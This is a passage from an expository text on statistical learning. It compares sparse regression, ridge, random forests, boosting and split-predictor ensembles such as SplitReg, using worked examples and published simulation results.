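Suppose the signal variance and the noise variance are both 1, so that always predicting the mean has an excess error of 1 and a total error of 2. With five active predictors and C near 1, a sparse method has a total error of about 1.46, which closes about half the gap between predicting the mean and a perfect model. If C were 2, its total error would be 1.92 and most of that benefit would disappear. With 100 active predictors, the rate is more than three times the excess error of predicting the mean. A well-tuned sparse method wouldn't do that badly,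 because it can select no predictors and predict the mean, but the theory no longer guarantees anything better. Fifty observations can't determine 100 weights, even if we know which predictors are active.

Ridge doesn't do much better here. Its error formula doesn't contain s, the number of active predictors, so its error is about 1.95 whether s is 5 or 100. Ridge's coefficients are always a weighted sum of the 50 observed rows, and when 500 predictors are independent, such a sum can capture only about 50/500, or 10%, of the signal. If the true coefficients are drawn from one normal distribution, ridge with the right penalty is the best possible method, so a random forest couldn't beat 1.95 either.

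When many predictors each have a small effect, a sparse model loses the most accuracy if there are enough observations to estimate those effects. If there are far more independent predictors than observations, it loses little, because no method can recover much of the signal.

### The "illusion of sparsity" in economic data

Economists have argued for years about whether a few predictors matter in their data or many do. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) tries to estimate the answer rather than assume it. In its linear model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ². A small q makes the model sparse, and a small γ² shrinks the coefficients heavily. The prior on q is uniform, so it favors no level of sparsity before the data are seen. Without shrinkage, the model could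 limit overfitting only by dropping predictors, which would almost guarantee a sparse result.

They applied this to six well-known data sets.

| Outcome | Observations | Candidate predictors | Estimated share of predictors to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 659 | 130 | Most likely about 23% |
| Economic growth by country | 90 | 60 | Most likely all |
| Yearly US stock market return above Treasury bills | 68 | 16 | Data barely informative |
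| Monthly returns of individual US stocks | About 1.4 million | 144 | Intermediate |
| Change in murder rates by US state | 576 | 284 | Close to zero |
| Court rulings for property owners in government takings cases | 312 | 138 | Most likely all |

Only the murder data looked sparse. One predictor, squared income, appeared in 65% of the models that the procedure sampled, and the next most frequent appeared in about 10%. For industrial production, the best models used around 30 of the 130 predictors, but different models used different ones, and the procedure did not consistently exclude any.

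Giannone and colleagues then fitted the models to part of each data set and forecast the rest. Except on the murder data, averages of models with at most five or ten predictors generally forecast worse than an average over models of all sizes. The single best small model typically forecast even worse. The lasso and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and then only slightly.

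To check that the method doesn't find dense models everywhere, the team also tested it on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 were active. Its estimates of the share of active predictors were close to the true share when the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance. When they explained 5%, it usually estimated too few active predictors, so a weak signal alone would not have produced the dense results.

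All six data sets have more observations than predictors, which limits what they can show about problems with more predictors than observations, such as 30 rats and 200 genes. The growth data come closest, because the forecasting exercise fitted models to 45 countries with 60 predictors. In that exercise, the model with all the predictors did best.

### Dense, or merely faint?

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, objected to the normal distribution that Giannone and colleagues used for the nonzero coefficients. That distribution puts a lot of probability near zero, and a model that gives a predictor a tiny coefficient fits the data about as well as one that leaves the predictor out. The procedure may therefore include many predictors that have almost no effect.

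To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to five of the data sets. The procedure included these fake predictors 1.6% and 3.9% of the time in the murder data, 56% and 55% in the growth data, and 71% and 48% in the stock market data. One of the fake predictors ranked third among the 18 stock market predictors.

They also replaced the normal distribution with one with fatter tails, which makes "included" and "excluded" easier to tell apart. With the fattest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30.

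These results are a good reason not to take the last column of the table literally, especially for the growth and stock market data. They cast less doubt on the forecasting results, because the experiments measured which predictors the procedure included, not how well it forecast. Fava and Lopes themselves agree that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without statistical evidence.

Shen and Xiu offer a different explanation for why the lasso forecasts poorly on such data. They define signals as weak when predicting zero is, to a first approximation, as good as the best possible method. (The outcome has a mean of zero in their setup, so predicting zero means ignoring the predictors.) They prove that in this situation a suitably tuned ridge regression still beats predicting zero by a small margin, but the lasso doesn't at any penalty. The lasso can't distinguish weak predictors from useless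 ones, so a penalty strong enough to exclude the useless ones excludes them all, whereas ridge shrinks coefficients without excluding any predictors.

Ridge can beat the lasso even when the true model is sparse. Shen and Xiu simulated 1,000 data sets with 500 observations and 300 predictors, where about a fifth of the predictors were active and together explained 5% of the variance. Ridge predicted better than a constant forecast of zero in well over half of the data sets. The lasso's median result was a tie with the zero forecast, and in 360 data sets their errors were identical. When the predictors explained 50% of the variance, the lasso did better than ridge. Ridge outperforming the lasso is therefore weak evidence that the true model is dense.

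The possible gains were small. Ridge's median improvement over a model with all coefficients set to zero works out to roughly 0.2% of the noise variance, whereas knowing the true coefficients would have gained about 5%. Gains this small could still matter in finance, where, according to Hastie and colleagues, explaining even 2% of the variance in returns would be huge.

Not all ensembles benefited from the weak signals either. In the same simulations, random forests beat a forecast of zero more often than not, but boosted trees did not. The forests used all 300 predictors on average, while the boosted trees used about 28 and so behaved more like the lasso. Shen and Xiu offer this explanation as a conjecture, since they have no theory for trees. It suggests that a black box has to spread its weight across many predictors to exploit weak signals, and that size alone isn't enough.

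On real data, they used updated versions of five of the six data sets and a different one for individual stock returns. Against an intercept-only baseline, the signals were weak in four of the six. When the baseline also included the variables that economic theory recommends, the remaining signals were weak in all six.

More recent work in finance also finds that sparsity hurts. Researchers usually explain asset prices with about five factors. In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026), a prior that favored such small models worsened the performance of an averaged model. Here too, it is hard to tell whether the cause is faint signals or numerous ones, since financial signals are faint and may also be numerous. The distinction may not matter much to someone choosing a forecasting method, because a single sparse equation predicts worse in both cases.

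### Sparse in one coding, dense in another

Whether the true relationship is sparse also depends on how the researcher codes the predictors. Suppose an outcome depends on age only through whether a person is over 40. If the predictors are yes-or-no variables for "over 20," "over 21" and so on through every age in the data, the true relationship has one active predictor. If each year of age has its own yes-or-no variable instead, the true relationship has dozens. Both sets carry the same information, so least squares gives the same predictions with either, but the lasso generally doesn't.

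Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much arbitrary modeling choices change the results of three published studies. Each study estimated a single causal effect and used a sparse method to choose control variables. One estimated how far wartime deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South, with 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls. The sparse method's estimate was 0.548. Changing only arbitrary details, such as the reference state and year, produced estimates from 0.242 to 0.657, a spread of about three standard errors.

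The team also tested sparsity. If only a few controls matter, the lasso should fit the data almost as well as least squares with all the controls, and the two should give similar estimates of the causal effect. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. For five, at least one test rejected it under every recoding the team tried.

The tests are stricter than a forecaster needs. Reliable estimates of a causal effect require the number of active controls to be small compared with √p / log p, which is about 5 when p is 1,000, while accurate prediction only requires it to be small compared with p / log p, which is about 145. Both figures are orders of magnitude, not cutoffs. Kolesár and colleagues also say that arbitrary coding matters less for prediction, because errors average out over many predictions and a researcher can check accuracy on held-out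 data. Their advice to use plain least squares unless p is close to n or larger doesn't cover a case with 30 rats and 200 genes.

How the variables are coded still matters for interpretation, as much in prediction as anywhere else. An equation may be short only because someone happened to choose convenient variables.

### When a few predictors can stand in for many

The arithmetic so far assumed independent predictors, but Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026), in *GeneICL*, describe gene readings as strongly correlated and highly redundant, because cells regulate groups of genes together. With such correlation, a few genes can be enough to predict an outcome that depends on many.

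Suppose that all 200 genes affect the outcome equally and every pair has a correlation of r. The best equation using k of them gives each the same weight, and the share of the signal it captures is

k (1 + 199r) / (200 (1 + (k − 1)r)).

| Genes in the equation | Share of signal captured, r = 0 | Share of signal captured, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 84% |
| 10 | 5% | 91% |
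| 30 | 15% | 97% |

Correlated genes move up and down together, and ten of them are enough to measure that common movement well. At an SNR of 1, the best ten-gene equation scores about 1.09 with these correlated genes and 1.95 with independent ones. Any ten genes would do equally well here.

The ten-gene equation's accuracy depends on the genes moving together and their effects on the outcome adding up. If half the genes raised the outcome and half lowered it by the same amount, the effects of their shared movement would cancel out, and ten genes would again capture about 5% of the signal, even with correlations of 0.5.

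Correlation can also make a sparse relationship look dense. Giannone and colleagues found that when a few active predictors are very highly correlated with many inactive ones, their method may report a dense model, because a combination of the inactive predictors can replace the active ones. For prediction, it doesn't much matter whether the sparse or the dense description is right.

Principal-component regression uses the predictors' tendency to vary together. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the predictors that varies most across observations, with the squared weights summing to 1. The second varies most among the weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The method then fits an ordinary regression on the leading components instead of the genes. Thirty rats yield at most 29 components, however many genes there are, and together these components reproduce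 the 30 rats' readings exactly.

Ridge regression does something similar, but gradually. With the penalty ½λ times the sum of squared coefficients, it multiplies the least-squares weight on each component by

d / (d + λ),

where d is the sum of squares of that component's values across the observations. With 30 rats and 200 standardized genes that all have correlations of 0.5, d is about 3,000 for the first component and averages about 100 for the rest. At λ = 300, ridge keeps about 90% of the weight on the first component and about a quarter of the weight on a typical later one. It trusts the common movement and discounts everything else, which is why it can do much better with correlated genes than its score of 1.95 with 500 independent predictors would suggest.

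According to Bohl and colleagues, linear models on principal components have been strong competitors in several independent benchmarks on gene data. Any comparison used to claim that a forest or another black box beats "simple" models on such data should therefore include such a model as well as the lasso.

Both methods produce a single linear equation, but it isn't sparse. Each principal component is a weighted sum of all 200 genes, so an equation with two components still has 200 coefficients when written in terms of the genes. Computing it by hand takes about 400 arithmetic operations, compared with 20 for a ten-gene equation, and a lab has to measure all 200 genes in every new rat.

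## How averaging many models lowers prediction error

Ridge regression uses every gene and limits the damage from noise through shrinkage. A random forest also uses nearly every gene, but it averages hundreds of models whose errors differ. Despite their different forms, the two methods have overlapping effects. This matters for sparse models because a short equation can reproduce shrinkage far more easily than it can reproduce 500 trees.

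### The error of an average

Consider one new rat, and let f be the part of its TRIM32 activity that the genes determine. A model trained on 30 other rats predicts some value g, and the same method trained on a different 30 would predict a somewhat different value. The method's bias is the average of g over all the samples it might have received, minus f. Its variance measures how much g moves from sample to sample. The expected squared gap is

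expected (g − f)² = bias² + variance.

Averaging this over rats and dividing by σ² gives the part of relative prediction error above 1.

When an ensemble averages the predictions of G models, its bias is the average of their biases. If one method produced all the models, as in a forest, their biases are equal, so averaging doesn't change the bias.

The variance does change. The variance of a sum of G predictions is the sum of their G variances plus one covariance for each of the G(G − 1) ordered pairs of models. Dividing the sum by G divides its variance by G², so

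variance of the average = (1/G) × (average variance) + ((G − 1)/G) × (average covariance).

An ensemble's expected squared error is the square of its models' average bias plus a variance term and a covariance term. Two models have a high covariance when the training samples that push one prediction too high also push the other too high. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this decomposition of the error to Ueda and Nakano (1996).

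If each model's prediction has a variance of 1 and every pair of predictions has a covariance of 0.25, the average of five predictions has a variance of 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.40.

| Covariance between models | One model | Five models | 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If the models in an ensemble have equal variances and equal covariances, averaging more of them lowers the ensemble's variance toward their covariance, but never below it. Averaging five models achieves 80% of the possible reduction, whatever the covariance is, so an ensemble small enough to read may get most of that reduction.

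For any single prediction, the squared error of an ensemble that averages its members equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their predictions from the ensemble's. If the truth is 5 and two models predict 4 and 9, their squared errors are 1 and 16, which average 8.5. The ensemble predicts 6.5 and has a squared error of 2.25. The difference, 6.25, is the squared distance of each prediction from 6.5. The ensemble's squared error therefore never exceeds the members' average, but it can exceed that of the best member, as it does here for the model that predicted 4.

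### Weak members need a crowd

The formula also explains why a forest can predict well even when its individual trees predict poorly. For example, two methods of building members might have the same bias. The first produces noisy models that differ a lot, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.2. The second produces steadier models that are more alike, with a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25.

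With five models, the noisy ensemble has a variance of 0.96 and the steady one 0.30. With 500 models, the noisy ensemble's variance falls to 0.21, below the steady one's 0.25. The two variances are equal at about 70 models. The formula divides the models' own variance by the number of models, G, so a fifth of it remains in an ensemble of five and almost none in a large one.

Random forests can gain a lot from averaging because their individual trees can be very inaccurate. In *When do Random Forests work?*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated a linear outcome with five predictors, 100 observations and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. From their figures, a single tree would have a relative prediction error of about 2.6, compared with 2 for always predicting the mean. The forest of 500 trees had an error of about 1.3. By the variance formula, a forest of five trees would have an error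 of about 1.6.

Wood and colleagues saw the same effect on images of handwritten digits. With few trees, the forest made more errors than a simpler ensemble of less variable trees, but it eventually made fewer errors than that ensemble as trees were added to both. The reliance on many trees also limits interpretability, because, as Christidis and colleagues point out, the individual members of such ensembles are not reliable on their own. A geneticist therefore can't treat one tree as an explanation.

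### How a random forest makes its trees differ

A forest follows four steps, shown here with 30 rats and 200 genes.

1. Draw 30 rats at random with replacement. About 19 different rats appear in the draw, some of them more than once.
2. Pick a third of the genes at random as candidates for the first split. For each candidate and each possible cutoff, divide the rats into two groups and add up the squared distances of their outcomes from their group's mean. Use the gene and cutoff with the smallest total.
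3. Split each group again in the same way, with a fresh random draw of candidates every time, until the groups are small. The usual software stops at about five observations.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for several hundred trees and average their predictions.

The trees differ because they are grown on different resamples and because each split chooses from a different random set of predictors. Without the random choice of predictors, the procedure is called bagging, which Breiman proposed in 1996, five years before random forests. Bagged trees tend to resemble each other. If one gene is by far the strongest predictor, nearly every bagged tree splits on it first. In a random forest, about two thirds of the trees can't use that gene for their first split.

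Wood and colleagues compared bagged trees and random forests on California house prices, with 30 trees in each ensemble. A single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47, and bagging such trees lowered it to 0.35. Bagging trees of unlimited depth gave 0.30, and a random forest gave 0.28. The forest's trees had the highest variance, but their predictions also differed most from one another, which more than offset this.

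Most later work on why forests succeed compares them with bagging, because the random candidates are the only difference between the two.

### How boosting makes its trees differ

Gradient boosting needs no randomness. It starts by predicting the mean for every rat and computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions. It fits a small tree to those residuals, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the predictions, and repeats:

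new prediction = old prediction + ν × (tree fitted to the current residuals).

The fraction ν, called the learning rate, is often 0.1 or less. If a rat's TRIM32 level were 1 above the mean and every tree predicted the rat's residual perfectly, the error at ν = 0.1 would be 0.9 after one tree, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after 50. Actual trees predict group averages, so the error shrinks less regularly.

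In boosting, small steps limit how far any one tree can pull the prediction toward a chance pattern. Stopping early is also a form of shrinkage, because it leaves the predictions closer to the mean than a full fit would. Mentch and Hooker note that early work on boosting drew analogies to the lasso.

The variance formula is much less helpful for boosted trees than for forests because each boosted tree has a different target. Each tree corrects the ones before it, so its own bias as a predictor of TRIM32 means little. Wood and colleagues found that adding trees to a bagged ensemble of one-split trees improved accuracy purely through diversity, leaving the average bias and variance of its members unchanged. When they boosted such trees, average bias, average variance and diversity all changed as the ensemble grew.

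### Randomness as a shrinkage penalty

Breiman explained the accuracy of forests in line with the formula. Choosing candidate variables at random lowers the correlation between trees, which lowers the variance of their average. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, thought this explanation was incomplete because there are many ways to make trees differ, and Breiman himself had noticed that choosing candidates at random worked better than most of them.

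They measured effective degrees of freedom, whose formula is

degrees of freedom = (1/σ²) × the sum, over observations, of the covariance between fitted value and outcome.

A method that always predicts the sample mean has one degree of freedom, and a method that reproduces all n outcomes exactly has n. Degrees of freedom carry a price. If the same predictor values came with new outcomes, the expected mean squared error would exceed the error on the training outcomes by

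2σ² × (degrees of freedom) / n.

With 30 observations, each degree of freedom costs about 7% of the noise variance.

Mentch and Zhou estimated the degrees of freedom of forests that drew 10%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the predictors as candidates at each split (100% is bagging). They used three linear problems, the largest with 100 observations and 1,000 predictors, and one nonlinear problem. In all four, drawing fewer candidates gave fewer degrees of freedom at any given limit on tree size. This held at signal-to-noise ratios of both 3.52 and 0.09. The random draw therefore acts much like the penalty λ in ridge or the lasso.

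Reducing a model's degrees of freedom usually loosens its fit to the training data, but it also lowers the complexity penalty by an amount proportional to the noise variance σ². Fewer degrees of freedom should therefore help most when noise is high.

One study compared random forests with bagging at ten signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0.05 to 6. It used a linear problem with 500 observations and 100 predictors, and a nonlinear problem with an interaction at three sample sizes. The forest's advantage shrank as the SNR rose, and bagging eventually became more accurate. The best number of candidate predictors per split also rose with the SNR.

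In a test on 15 real data sets, random forests improved relative to bagging as more artificial noise was added to the outcomes, apart from small initial dips in two data sets. Five of the 15 had hundreds of predictors or few observations. One had 1,142 predictors for 274 compounds and another had 110 predictors for 22 observations, so the evidence covers some problems with more predictors than observations.

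These results also count against the theory that forests succeed because they fit the training data perfectly and confine the effect of each noisy point to nearby predictions. If that were true, forests should do best when there is little noise. Regression forests also don't fit the training data perfectly, because each resample omits about 37% of the observations, and the trees that weren't trained on an observation pull its fitted value away from its outcome.

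### The same trick with linear equations

If choosing from a random set of variables acts as a penalty, it should help models other than trees. Mentch and Zhou tested this with randomized forward selection, which runs forward stepwise selection on many resamples of the data and considers only a random set of variables at each step. Each run refits the weights by least squares and stops at a chosen number of variables. The method then averages the resulting equations into one.

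With uncorrelated predictors and no resampling, the averaged weight of a predictor is its least-squares weight multiplied by the share of equations that include it. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (Chen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for those shares. Suppose there are very many predictors, each equation uses ten, and a random third of the predictors are candidates at each step. Ordinary forward selection keeps the ten strongest predictors at full weight and drops the rest. Under the formula, averaging reduces the weights gradually instead, keeping about 98% of the strongest predictor's weight, 55% of the tenth's, 44% of the eleventh's and 12% of the fifteenth's.

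Averaging resembles shrinkage, except that predictors below the cutoff gain weight while those above it lose some. The adjustment depends on a predictor's rank, unlike the lasso's shrinkage.

In simulations with 100 observations and 10 predictors, the randomized linear ensemble beat the lasso and the relaxed lasso at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) when the number of candidate predictors was tuned. Even when that number was fixed at a third of the predictors, the ensemble beat the lasso at every SNR tested, both in this setting and with 500 observations and 100 predictors.

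The results were different with 1,000 predictors and 50 or 100 observations. Most methods did about equally well at low signal-to-noise ratios. At higher ones, the relaxed lasso, which yields one short equation, was substantially better than the others. Averaging hundreds of linear equations gave no clear advantage over fitting one well, although people expect ensembles to do better on this kind of problem. The simulated outcomes depended on only five or ten predictors, which suits a short equation.

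### Where the explanations disagree

Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, questioned whether degrees of freedom fully explain why random forests can predict better than bagging. They limited the size of the bagged trees so that bagging had the same degrees of freedom as a forest. This version did no better than ordinary bagging at any SNR, while the forest did better than ordinary bagging at low SNRs. The way a method reduces flexibility therefore seems to matter, as well as the amount.

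They also built a problem where forests predict better than bagging when there is little noise. The outcome rises steadily with one predictor and drops sharply when a second lies between 0.60 and 0.65. A tree needs two splits to isolate that narrow band, and the first barely improves the fit, so a bagged tree keeps splitting on the first predictor. At some splits, a forest has only the second predictor to choose from, so it can find the band. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, the forest's test error was 37% lower than bagging's.

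Chen and colleagues found something similar for linear equations. They proved that random candidates can help even without noise, because a step-by-step search can commit early to a predictor that looks good alone but rules out a better combination. They also showed that random candidates can raise the degrees of freedom when a few strong predictors stand out clearly from useless ones, which a ridge or lasso penalty never does with uncorrelated predictors. In their simulation with 1,000 observations and ten true predictors out of 100, randomization lowered prediction error at every equation length when the SNR was 0.05 or 0.25. At an SNR of 1, it raised error for equations with exactly ten predictors and lowered it at every other length.

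Revelas and colleagues measured the parts of Breiman's explanation separately. The table shows their results for the linear problem with five predictors and 100 observations, with bias and variance divided by the noise variance. The last column is 1 plus these two values before rounding.

| SNR | Method | Correlation between trees | Squared bias | Variance | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
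| 0.05 | Bagging | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | Forest | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 1 | Bagging | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| 1 | Forest | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 6 | Bagging | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| 6 | Forest | 0.06 | 1.57 | 0.25 | 2.82 |

At every SNR, limiting each split to random candidate predictors roughly halved the ensemble's variance and made the trees less alike, if anything more so when there was little noise. But it also raised the bias, since a tree that can't always use the best predictor fits the signal less well. The random candidates lowered the total error at an SNR of 0.05, where there was hardly any bias to raise, but increased it at an SNR of 6, where bias was the larger part of the error.

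Revelas and colleagues agree with Mentch and Zhou that, in smooth problems like this one, forests gain most in noisy data and lose to bagging in clean data. The two explanations are largely compatible. A shrinkage penalty increases bias to reduce variance, and random split candidates do the same by making trees less alike. But Revelas and colleagues reject the claims that trees become less alike only in noisy data and that the SNR alone determines which method predicts better.

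In simulations with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and 250 observations, bagging's error was 0.9% higher than a random forest's when there were five useful predictors and one useless one. With 55 useless predictors, bagging's error was 1.9% lower, because the forest's random draws often left a tree with mostly useless candidates. When all 60 predictors had correlations of 0.5 with each other, the forest was ahead again, by 0.8%, because a tree that lost the best candidate could often use a similar one with little harm.

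Gene data have many useless predictors and a lot of correlation, so these two effects work against each other. The simulations stop at 60 predictors, so they can't show which effect would be larger with 200 genes and 30 rats. The differences are also small. The forest's largest advantage over bagging in this problem comes at an SNR of 0.05, where both ensembles in the table score worse than the 1.05 for always predicting the mean.

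### What a single equation can copy

A single model can provide some of the benefit of averaging. Mentch and Zhou proved this for a simple case with p uncorrelated predictors and more observations than predictors. Fitting least squares to m randomly chosen predictors and averaging over very many such draws multiplies each ordinary least-squares coefficient by m/p. For example, using half the predictors in each fit halves every coefficient. Ridge regression with λ = (p − m)/m gives the same equation when each predictor is standardized so that its squares sum to 1.

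The match with ridge is less exact outside this case. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers later showed ridge-like behavior for some correlated predictors too, but their theory mostly covers models that choose predictors without looking at the outcome. Trees and forward selection use the outcome to choose predictors, and the extra gains from better searching arise in these methods.

On noisy data, a forest may predict better than a sparse equation chosen by plain best subset selection partly because the forest applies shrinkage and subset selection does not. A fair comparison would use the relaxed lasso or subset selection with shrinkage, which shrink the coefficients and still keep the equation short.

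A single short equation can't capture the signal that an average of many equations collects from weak predictors the short one leaves out. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which forward selection has only one randomly chosen candidate at each step. The average of many ten-predictor equations built this way has ten degrees of freedom, the same as one equation with ten predictors fixed in advance, but it uses every predictor in the data. With 200 genes, a reader would have 200 weights to interpret.

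An ensemble of five ten-gene equations would use at most 50 genes and could still remove much of the variance. But a fifth of each equation's own variance would remain, so random draws are a poor way to build the ensemble. Each equation would have to be accurate and still differ from the others.

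## How predictors are split among a few sparse models

Christidis and colleagues use a single optimization to look for equations that are both accurate and different from one another. They fit all the equations together, without random draws, and limit how many can use the same gene.

### The joint problem

Their method, Multi-Model Subset Selection, extends best subset selection from one equation to G equations. (They also call the problem Best Split Selection.) It solves

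minimize RSS₁ + RSS₂ + … + RSS_G, with at most t predictors in each equation and each predictor in at most u equations.

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares of the first equation on its own, RSS₂ is that of the second, and so on. The ensemble averages the predictions of the G equations.

The limit t caps the number of genes in each equation, as in best subset selection, and u controls how diverse the equations are. At u = 1, no two equations share a gene. At u = G, any gene can appear in every equation, so all G equations solve the same best subset problem and come out identical. Their average is then the ordinary best subset equation. Choosing u by cross-validation can therefore lead to a model that doesn't split the genes at all.

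Each equation has to fit the outcomes by itself. If the method instead minimized the squared error of the average, splitting the predictors would achieve nothing. Any equation with G × t predictors can be split into G equations with t predictors each, and if every weight is multiplied by G, their average is the original equation. The best ensemble would then be the best subset of G × t predictors, and it would overfit just as much.

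Exact search is even harder when splitting predictors among several models than in best subset selection. With 15 predictors, there are 30,826 subsets of at most ten, but about 172 million ways to build three models that each use at most ten predictors and have none in common. Letting the models share predictors adds more possibilities, and cross-validation repeats the whole search many times.

### The ensemble is still one linear equation

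The average of G linear equations is

average of (β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) = (average β₁) x₁ + … + (average βₚ) xₚ,

where a predictor that an equation leaves out counts as a weight of zero. The right-hand side is a single linear equation that uses every predictor appearing in at least one member.

A single equation can therefore express any prediction rule that splitting produces. If the split ensemble predicts better than the lasso, it does so because its weights are better.

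Splitting predictors among several equations also lets least squares find weights for more of them. With 50 observations, it can determine at most 49 weights in one equation, but it can determine 15 in each of five equations. Together, the five equations can use up to 75 genes, more than there are observations. A reader who wants a single combined equation then has to read up to 75 weights, but one content with five separate explanations can read 15 at a time.

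The same algebra works for yes-or-no outcomes if the models' linear scores are averaged before the logistic curve is applied. Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar (2021) combine their logistic models this way in *Data-Driven Logistic Regression Ensembles With Applications in Genomics*.

### SplitReg, the version with penalties

Christidis, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2017), in *Split Regularized Regression*, had already tackled the problem with penalties in place of the two limits. Their method, SplitReg, solves

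minimize [the sum over equations of RSS/(2n) + λ × (lasso or elastic net penalty)] + κ × overlap.

The overlap is the product of the absolute values of a gene's weights in two equations, summed over all genes and all pairs of equations. A gene with weights of 0.5 and −0.4 in two equations adds 0.2. A gene that appears in only one equation adds nothing. The constant κ controls how heavily overlap is penalized, as λ does for large weights.

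SplitReg uses coordinate descent, as the lasso does, with one change. In the version with a lasso penalty, the threshold for a gene in one equation is

λ + κ × (the sum of that gene's absolute weights in the other equations).

Suppose gene A has an association of 0.6 with what the second equation leaves unexplained, and λ is 0.1. If no other equation uses gene A, its weight in the second equation is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If gene A already has a weight of 0.5 in the first equation and κ is 1.2, the threshold rises to 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. This is above 0.6, so gene A stays out of the second equation. If κ is 0.4 instead and the genes are uncorrelated, the weights in the two equations adjust until both are about 0.36.

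Fitting any one equation is a convex problem when the others are held fixed. The whole problem isn't convex, so the algorithm can stop at a solution that no single change improves even though a better one exists.

Christidis and colleagues proved that SplitReg's predictions approach the truth as the sample grows, under conditions on the penalties and the true weights. With a lasso penalty, their bound on half the average squared gap between the ensemble's fitted values and the truth is

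2λ × (sum of the true absolute weights) + ½κ(G − 1) × (sum of the true squared weights).

The bound grows with both κ and the number of equations. The theorem therefore shows only that a small diversity penalty does no lasting harm, not that it helps. It also applies only to the global minimum, which the algorithm may not find.

Cross-validation chooses the penalties λ and κ alternately. It starts with κ = 0, where every equation is the same ordinary lasso (or elastic net), and finds the best λ on a grid of 100 values. It then finds the best κ for that λ, searches λ again, and repeats until the estimated error stops falling. The ordinary lasso is always among the candidates, so SplitReg uses it when splitting doesn't lower the estimated error. The number of equations matters less. In a simulation with 1,000 predictors and 100 observations, relative prediction error was 1.27 with two equations,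 1.22 with five, and 1.19 with 30.

### Searching for the split directly

With penalties, λ and κ don't directly set how many genes an equation uses or how many equations share a gene, which is a drawback for anyone who wants short equations. Penalties also shrink the weights, which can hurt when the signal is strong. Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar therefore went back to the hard limits t and u and adapted the projected gradient descent that Bertsimas and colleagues had used for a single equation.

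1. Start with G empty equations. For each one, find the unused gene that would lower its RSS the most, and compute the p-value of a standard F-test for adding it. Give the gene to the equation with the smallest p-value and remove it from the pool. Continue until no remaining gene passes a chosen p-value threshold, or until the equations are full at n − 1 genes. Then run a lasso on each equation's genes.
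2. Take the first equation and list its allowed genes, which are those that appear in at most u − 1 of the other equations. Repeat the update β ← keep the t largest allowed entries of [β + (1/L) Xᵀ(y − Xβ)], and set the rest to zero. Stop when the RSS hardly changes.
3. Refit the weights of the chosen genes by least squares.
4. Do the same for each of the other equations in turn.
5. Raise u from 1 to 2 and repeat steps 2 to 4, starting from the equations already found. Continue up to u = G.
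6. Repeat all this for each candidate value of t, and keep the t and u with the lowest error in five-fold cross-validation.

The first step already tends to separate genes that can substitute for each other. Suppose genes A and B are near-copies and A is the strongest predictor. A enters the first equation. B would then add almost nothing to that equation but a great deal to an empty one, so choosing the smallest p-value places B in a different equation.

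The update in step 2 is the same as in best subset selection, except that it considers only the allowed predictors, and it can get stuck in the same way. At u = G the exact solution would be G identical equations, but the algorithm may still return different ones because each can stop at a different solution.

Christidis and colleagues describe an optional remedy of visiting the equations in different random orders and keeping the best result. Five equations can be put in 120 orders, so this can take a lot of computation. They do not use it in their own experiments because, they argue, a good starting point makes it less necessary.

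In the simulations with 50 observations and five equations, cross-validation chose among five values of u and three of t (15, 20 and 25). It tested each of the 15 combinations on ten held-out observations at a time, so the choice of how much to split the predictors is noisy.

The final refit uses plain least squares with no explicit shrinkage, so all the shrinkage in the ensemble comes from averaging the equations.

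### What splitting does to the weights

For uncorrelated predictors, that shrinkage is crude. In the earlier example of three uncorrelated predictors with least-squares coefficients of 3, 1.2 and 0.4, two one-predictor equations that share no predictors could use the first with a weight of 3 and the second with a weight of 1.2. Their average has weights of 1.5, 0.6 and 0. Its squared error is 2.61 if the true coefficients are (3, 0, 0) and 2.77 if they are (3, 1.2, 0.4), worse in both cases than least squares, best subset selection, the lasso or the relaxed lasso. With u = 2, both equations would use the first predictor at its full weight of 3, and the errors would be 0 and 1.60.

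SplitReg has a milder effect here, but with two equations and uncorrelated predictors, its final equation is one an elastic net can also produce. Christidis, Lakshmanan and colleagues solved this case by hand for a lasso penalty. When κ is below 1, both equations give a predictor the lasso's weight divided by 1 + κ, so their average does too. When κ is above 1, only one equation uses the predictor, at the full lasso weight, and averaging halves it. An elastic net divides the lasso's weights by 1 + λ₂, so it gives the same final equation with λ₂ = κ in the first case and λ₂ = 1 in the second.

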